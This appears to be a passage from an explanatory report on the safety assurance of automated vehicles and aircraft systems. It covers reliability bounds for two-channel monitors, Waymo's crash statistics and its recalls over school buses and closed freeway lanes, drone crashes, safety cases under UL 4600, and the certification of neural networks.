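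Auto GCAS waits as long as possible before intervening because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If it kept intervening early, they would have reason to turn it off. An unnecessary pull-up could also be dangerous, as a wrong automatic command was on the 737 MAX. The pilot can override the system, but it can also act when the pilot is unconscious, according to Defence Blog.

The U.S. Air Force reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate under the tested conditions is about one in 560 recoveries. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software, and it had saved four pilots. Defence Blog reproduced a later manufacturer's count of ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, but that count is several years old. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says only that the system has saved "numerous"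 pilots. The F-35 has had the system since 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining F-16 units in March 2026.

These rescues are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require knowing how many times it should have acted and did not. The system would have trouble with a new tower missing from its map.

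### A channel that might be perfect

Shared difficult cases make it hard to multiply the failure probabilities of two imperfect programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that engineers can use. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and has been analysed so thoroughly, that it may have none. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. The probability that the system fails when it is needed then satisfies

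P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. B's design is either faultless or not before an input arrives, so its imperfection does not depend on that input. If the probability that A fails and the probability that B is imperfect are both known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next input, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The product is an upper bound on the system's probability of failure because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

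Suppose A fails in one emergency out of 10,000, and an assessor is 99.9% sure that B is perfect. Multiplying A's failure rate by the remaining one-in-a-thousand doubt about B gives a system failure rate of at most one emergency in 10 million. If an emergency arises once per 100 hours, that is at most one failure per billion hours.

"Perfect" here means that B's design will never fail to do what safety requires, so a program that correctly implements a wrong requirement does not count. Hardware can still break, and engineers must add those failures separately. One channel must not be able to disable the other. The bound covers only failures to act, so engineers need a separate calculation for the risk that a monitor intervenes unnecessarily and causes harm.

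Assessors never know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about A and B may be connected. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that A fails once in 10,000 emergencies and that B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. The other 1% covers the possibility that both teams misunderstood the problem, which would make the figures one in 100 and one in ten. Multiplying the average values gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, but the correct method, averaging the products, gives 10⁻⁵, about 25 times as much. Littlewood and Povyakalo look for safe conclusions despite such uncertainty in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which might have faults but would almost never fail, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

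The 99.9% figure is also difficult to justify. Justifying it from a track record alone would require about 3,000 comparable monitors, all faultless. Assessors will have far fewer, so they must rely on proofs, reviews and judgement. The method makes that judgement explicit and requires a much weaker belief than a direct claim of one failure per billion hours would.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The monitors for braking and terrain check a physical quantity. A network that recognises objects in camera images has no equally simple limit to check, so some designs monitor whether its input resembles its training data. One method measures how far the network's internal values are from those the training images produced. Another runs several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Both methods raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold.

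Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise too many false alarms. Suppose a car meets 1,000 distinct scenes an hour, and one in 100,000 contains something its network cannot handle. Suppose also that a monitor catches 95% of those scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary ones. In 100 hours, the car would meet one scene it cannot handle, and the monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms, or one every 72 seconds. If the monitor's scores follow the Gaussian curves used earlier for hazard alarms, reducing false alarms to one per 100 hours would cut the share of unfamiliar scenes it catches from 95% to about 16%.

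A measured miss rate is also hard to generalise. Engineers measure it on unfamiliar scenes they have collected, and the monitor may do worse on scenes that nobody thought to collect. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to danger, since a strange advertisement on a bus may be harmless and the network may miss a pedestrian in an ordinary-looking street.

A monitor trained on the same images as the network it checks may have the same blind spots. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore describes two levels of protection. In the first, several learned models interpret the surroundings, and a voter discards results that differ strongly from the rest. The second is a separate fallback path that uses deterministic methods without machine learning, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share.

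The car's response to an alarm affects how many false alarms are tolerable. An emergency stop every 72 seconds would be dangerous, while slowing slightly and leaving a larger gap would mostly be annoying. A gentler response might let designers keep a sensitive threshold, but slowing slightly may not be enough when the alarm is real.

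## The operating record of driverless cars and drones

Waymo has the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would have had. They have also driven into closed freeway lanes and past school buses that were picking up children. Waymo reported no collisions from either problem, so neither affected its crash statistics.

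### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

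| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag, in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The Poisson intervals, calculated from the counts, treat the human benchmark rate as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

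Three serious crashes is a small sample, but the reduction has been stable. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reports 94% at 220 million. The count may be slightly too low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

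Koopman and Widen are concerned that automated vehicles could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians. The pedestrian figure covers injuries of any severity, so it does not show whether pedestrian deaths will rise, but pedestrians have so far benefited more than most other groups.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human rate in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
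2. Count the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes.
3. Give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.
4. For injury crashes, correct for those that nobody reported to the police.

The second step is needed because a crash can involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the crash count would make human drivers look 44% safer than they were.

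The third step can greatly change the result. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8, so a fleet that also averages 2.8 would have 42% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers with the same mix of driving. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

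In the fourth step, Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68 because a federal estimate puts the share of injury crashes that go unreported at 32%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities. It makes no correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

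### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo counts deaths in the category that has three crashes, so at most three of the classified crashes were fatal. The 95% upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none were fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. The US death rate is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, and it is a poor benchmark for city streets, so the record can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human-driven cars.

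The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused all these crashes, so the study can't show how often the software would cause fatal crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

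### Average drivers and empty cars

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says the comparison is meant to show its effect on road safety as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired drivers cover. As a rough illustration, if these drivers covered 10% of miles and caused half the harm, like the reckless drivers in the earlier invented example, the remaining drivers would have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68% lower.

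Waymo's cars are newer than average, but their age explains little of the company's lower rate of injury claims. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which could lower their injury rate because fewer people are at risk. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence that empty trips explain little of the drop in injury crashes, although it doesn't rule out a small effect.

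The totals combine miles from every software version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would make the results less precise and that combining versions is normal in vehicle safety research. The combined totals are reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but not for judging the latest update.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided while avoiding it, Waymo would not count the crash. Police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched, so the comparison is consistent, but it can miss some of the harm that human and automated drivers cause.

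A lower crash rate could also lead people to travel more. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, which it considers unrealistic. But the threshold depends on what the rides replace, as in the earlier example of passengers who switch from buses. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo would increase injury crashes only if it drove more than about 5.6 miles for each mile of human driving it replaced.

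### The insurance institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. The paper covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. It finds that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

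Companies report far more minor incidents than human drivers do. Until a rule change in 2025, a robotaxi scraping its underside while entering a car park counted as a crash. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and many don't report even those. The institute's researchers therefore removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or there was no real crash, which left 736 crashes from several companies.

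The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They decided that a crash would have been reported if an airbag deployed, but was unlikely to be if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged only 22% of the 736 crashes reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of which were operating without a driver.

Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, 68% fewer than the 203 expected at the human rate. A Poisson calculation from the 64 crashes gives a 95% interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction, but this does not allow for errors of judgement by the researchers. If they should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would be 37%.

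Counts of injury crashes depend less on such judgements about damage. The institute found an 81% reduction in these crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on the crash reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so an omission in those reports could affect both.

Their results for individual cities differ much more:

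| City | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 | IIHS, reportable crashes 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The institute had little data for Austin, where Waymo's driverless service had only just begun. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in all four cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Most of the variation in Waymo's column therefore comes from the human benchmark. The institute counted minor crashes as well as injuries and studied earlier years, and Waymo's adjustment for the busiest streets may also have widened the gap. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed unless both studies use the same adjustment and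 count the same kind of crash.

According to Smart Cities Dive, the institute also found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers. That rate should have been unusually high if Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, a fault known as phantom braking. Rear-end collisions still make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and they fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Needless braking may cause some of these crashes, but not enough to make Waymo worse than human drivers overall.

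Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. Waymo vehicles accounted for 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The count is not adjusted for mileage, so it mainly reflects that Waymo drives more than other companies. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling.

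Several of Waymo's most serious weaknesses came to light through individual incidents. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a single viral video, which is good advice about crash rates.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the error to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a stopped car as blocking the bus and move the car out of the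 way.

A sensible rule about making way for buses had interacted with a new prediction method and overridden a more important rule about staying still, although no part had broken. Engineers use STPA to look for conflicts of this kind, but they would have had to apply it again after the update.

The first incident Waymo linked to the fault was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar earlier incidents were likely. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for software, the repair may be just a remote update. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

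Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin had counted 20 citations by 1 December. The district said Waymo refused its request to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses.

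*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin by late January 2026 and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo said its defect began with the August release, so any Atlanta incident before then must have had another cause.

### The remote assistant's answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this as a preliminary finding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did,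 and no crash occurred.

After the Cruise crash, a remote worker might have prevented harm by keeping the car still, but here a remote worker's answer set a safely stopped car moving. Remote assistance reduces risk only if the assistants are more reliable than the software in the cases it refers to them, which are likely to be ambiguous. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus. This would delay some trips, but the car would usually be safe while it waited.

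Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses. If they do so often enough, Waymo's cars could be better than the average human driver even with these failures. Proving that would require knowing how many school buses each group met and how many it illegally passed. Waymo said only that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week.

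On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the 2025 update had worked. The agency said most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

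The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The original fault was on the road for only about two months, while NHTSA had much longer to collect later incidents. The update may also have corrected one cause and left others, such as mistakes by remote assistants. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or police officer to record the violation. Comparing the number of incidents per thousand bus encounters before and after the update would provide much better evidence.

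Waymo's injury figures could hardly have revealed that its cars were illegally passing school buses. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 32 incidents counted by January would add an expected 0.03 crashes to Waymo's total of 183. The average would barely change, even though the danger would be concentrated on children getting on and off buses.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. By these figures, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph, because the energy of a collision depends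 on the square of the speed.

This comparison starts when the child enters the road, with the car already travelling at 17 mph. A careful person might have been driving more slowly beside a school at drop-off time, so NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious beforehand. Waymo's quick braking is evidence of good reactions, but it doesn't establish whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared.

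### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's public comparison excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. They were also where it had some of its most persistent problems in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
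| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with updated software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed lanes |

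NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events in April and May that led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles. The software sometimes failed to recognise roadworks, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures.

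The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three came three days after Waymo had narrowed its operational design domain to reduce exposure to closures. Such a restriction works only if the company knows where the closures are or the car recognises a closure when it reaches one. Workers can move cones in minutes, and a stored map may not show the change.

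The California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips across the US but kept operating on city streets. In its 19 November recall, the company said it was still working on a remedy. As of 25 November, it had not resumed the freeway trips.

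Waymo stressed that none of these incidents had caused a collision or injury. Its two recalls cite 24 events in all. Even if the events were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as one in eight, the approximate 95% upper bound under the rule of three, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence that entering roadworks is safe.

The events were not independent. All 13 in the spring occurred on three days, because several cars met the same closure with the same software. The upper end of a 95% interval for the average number of events would be about three times the lower end if there were 13 independent failures, but 14 times if there were three. Waymo would also have to publish its freeway mileage, and preferably the number of closures its cars had met, for anyone to calculate how often they failed.

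### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed another recall the same day, about intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that had been hidden behind a large obstruction, according to the filing as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

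A human driver would normally remember the order to stop. The car needed to treat the order as valid until the officer gave a new one, even when it could no longer detect the officer. A test of hand-signal recognition alone would have missed this fault, because the car had recognised the signal and obeyed it.

Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes and hand signals each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

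Driverless cars have also had trouble with flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia in May after cars had entered flooded streets.

### Tesla and operators with too little data

Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by late July 2026, according to Electrek. At the institute's human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 1.5 reportable crashes over that distance and have a 21% chance of having none. Even with no crashes, the 95% upper bound on Tesla's rate would be 7.9 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. Tesla's much larger mileage with supervised systems doesn't show how often its cars would crash unsupervised, because human drivers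 prevent some of the crashes. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Outsiders have crash counts for other US companies but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles. Cruise's count may be higher because its vehicles crashed more often per mile, or just because they drove more miles.

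Baidu's Apollo Go, one of China's largest robotaxi services, has announced large mileage totals. A fair comparison with Waymo would also require a list of Apollo Go's crashes, using a matching definition of a crash, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same Chinese streets. A company's own count of serious accidents can't replace these, because the company decides which accidents to include.

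### Delivery drones

Zipline, an American drone delivery company that began by carrying medical supplies in Rwanda, had reported more than 100 million autonomous miles by 2025, or about 1.7 million flight hours at an assumed 60 mph. Even if its drones had killed no one on the ground, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.8 per million hours, above the SORA target of one. Much of that flying was also over thinly populated countryside, so it is weak evidence about the danger in a suburb.

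Amazon's MK30 drone has crashed several times. In December 2024, two crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Bloomberg's account of NTSB records, faulty lidar readings led the software to treat each drone as having landed and cut power to its propellers about 200 feet up. A recent software update had made the lidar more sensitive to rain.

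Cutting the power is the right action for a drone on the ground, but the software had wrongly registered that the drone had landed. A similar error pitched down Qantas Flight 72, when the plane's software acted on false readings. An earlier Amazon model had switches on its legs that detected contact with the ground. Rain would probably not have affected the switches in the same way, so requiring them to agree with the lidar might have kept the propellers running. Amazon denied that a different system would have prevented the crashes.

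In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. The FAA and the NTSB opened investigations. A crane may stand in one place for only a few days, so a drone that relied on a stored map could easily miss it. The two collisions alone do not establish that this was the cause.

In both pairs of crashes, as in Waymo's roadworks incidents, identical vehicles met the same conditions and failed in the same way. An operator could prevent the second failure by grounding its fleet after the first, but only if it learned of the first within minutes. Calculating a crash rate would require the MK30's flight hours, with test flights counted separately from deliveries because a company may deliberately test in worse weather than it allows for deliveries.

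## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Test results, proofs and operating records provide evidence about different aspects of a vehicle's safety, and none alone is enough to justify releasing it. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains claims about the vehicle, evidence for each claim, and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to make such an argument.

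### Five claims about a left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. Suppose a developer wants to argue that its driverless car makes these turns safely within its operational design domain. It could support that main claim with five narrower ones (all the figures are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
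|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car detects oncoming vehicles at least 120 metres away | Miss and false-alarm rates from recorded drives and track tests | The recordings include enough motorcycles, rain and low sun | The car first detects a motorcycle at 70 metres |
| 2. It turns only when it has time to clear the oncoming lanes | A proof of the rule for choosing gaps, and a simulation search for failures | Oncoming vehicles travel at 45 mph or less | Roadside measurements find drivers doing 60 mph |
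| 3. It does not hit people crossing the street it is entering | Simulated and track tests with pedestrians and cyclists | The car can see the crossing before it starts to turn | A parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is halfway through the turn |
| 4. No single fault leaves it stranded in front of traffic | Hazard analysis, and tests in which engineers disable parts | The main and backup computers have separate power supplies | One blown fuse stops both computers |
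| 5. It has at most one injury crash per 2 million turns | Importance sampling in simulation, then the operating record | Simulated drivers react as real ones do | Oncoming drivers brake hard more often than the simulation predicted |

The distance in the first claim comes from the second claim. The car takes five seconds to clear the oncoming lanes, and the developer adds a one-second margin. A vehicle at 45 mph covers about 120 metres in those six seconds. The proof, though still valid, would not apply to a vehicle at 60 mph, which would cover the same distance in 4.5 seconds and arrive while the turning car was still in its lane.

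A defeater is an observation or argument that undermines a claim. Listing defeaters in advance helps engineers know what to look for and makes it harder to explain away unfavorable evidence later.

A reviewer could accept all the evidence and still reject the argument. None of the first four claims covers a cyclist who overtakes on the left just as the car begins to turn, so the developer needs another claim or a reason why this can't happen. The developer also can't count the first and third claims as independent safeguards, because low sun could hide both an oncoming motorcycle and a pedestrian on the crossing.

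### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case but lets them choose the tests. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a pre-publication version, gives the example of a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough. The developer must support this claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The standard also has long lists of prompts to make developers consider unusual conditions.

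UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum risk. Koopman and Widen point out that it defines a safe vehicle as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to the safety case, which the developer writes. One developer could accept an injury crash every 2 million left turns and another one every 200,000, and both could call their cars safe. The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, so that a developer doesn't accept hundreds of small risks without noticing the total.

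### An indicator with a threshold

A safety case can also become wrong after release, as traffic changes and developers update the software. UL 4600 therefore uses safety performance indicators, which compare a measurement with a threshold to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

For the fifth claim, the developer could count the unprotected left turns in which an oncoming driver has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. Suppose the developer predicts in the safety case that this will happen in one turn out of 10,000, and assumes that one in 200 of those turns leads to an injury crash. That gives one injury crash per 2 million turns. At the predicted braking rate, a fleet that makes 50,000 unprotected left turns a week should make oncoming drivers brake this hard about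 five times a week.

The developer sets the threshold at 12 in one week. If the true average is five, a Poisson calculation gives a 0.55% chance of reaching 12 in a given week, or about one false alarm every three and a half years. If the average doubles to ten, the chance rises to 30% a week, and the fleet has a 76% chance of crossing the threshold within four weeks. Injury crashes would give a much slower warning. If their rate also doubled, the fleet would average 2.6 a year instead of 1.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

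The developer should also decide in advance how to respond if the fleet crosses the threshold. Here, the fleet could take longer routes to avoid unprotected left turns while engineers found out which claim had failed. Oncoming drivers might be going faster than 45 mph, or an update might have delayed detection. Even if the fleet kept crossing the threshold, raising it would be reasonable only with new evidence that hard braking leads to injuries less often than the developer had assumed.

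Like other near-miss records from a car's own sensors, this count leaves out anyone the car never detected. Cameras at a sample of intersections could check for such cases.

According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), the Assuring Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, aimed to build safety cases in which measurements from operation replace the evidence from development. In the left-turn example, the measured rate of hard braking would replace the predicted rate of one in 10,000, and the estimated crash rate would change with it.

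### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria the company uses before it releases important new software, introduces a new vehicle or expands to a new area. Industry standards and regulators define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
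| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds when other road users create a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
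| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and expected violations in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| Risk management | Every remaining risk above "very low", with a deadline for resolving it |
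| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service |

Each method has an owner, who reports on the new release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the final decision. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

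The predicted collision rate combines collisions from testing and earlier service with simulations of what could have happened in near misses. Waymo compares this rate with an adjusted human benchmark. To assess collision avoidance, it can compare the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number, so Waymo weighs them qualitatively. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Suppose a new version is predicted to have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but engineers discover that it fails to detect motorcycles at left turns when the sun is low. Fixing this might hardly change the predicted rate, but the criteria for severe scenarios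 and individual risks give the board a separate reason to address it.

The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, or limiting the fleet's mileage and introducing the software gradually. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company then monitors whether the cars meet the measures it used to approve the release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the safety case as a separate means of documenting and challenging this whole process.

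The guidelines give no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Until they do, outsiders can know what Waymo examines but not what result would make it refuse a release.

### Why neural networks don't fit aircraft certification

Aircraft software certification under DO-178C relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this works poorly for a neural network. Suppose a network has to find other aircraft in camera images. Engineers can require it to detect a light aircraft 2 kilometres away, but they can't point to the learned numbers that carry out that requirement. They also can't write detailed requirements for everything an aircraft might look like, because the network learns this from examples.

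Engineers learn little about a neural network from tests that execute every line of code. The network's output may also change slightly when they move it from the powerful computers used for training to a small processor on the aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to add "learning assurance" to the usual process, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data and training. Developers must define the conditions in which the neural network will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and test it on data they did not use for training. They must also estimate how well it will perform on new inputs, check that small changes to an image don't cause large errors, and show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. Users need enough explanation to understand the output, and the system must record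 data for monitoring and accident investigations.

Even a modest performance target can require a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that the network misses no more than one aircraft in 100,000 encounters requires 300,000 independent encounters without a miss, according to the rule of three. Three hundred thousand images from 100 flights would not be enough, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene.

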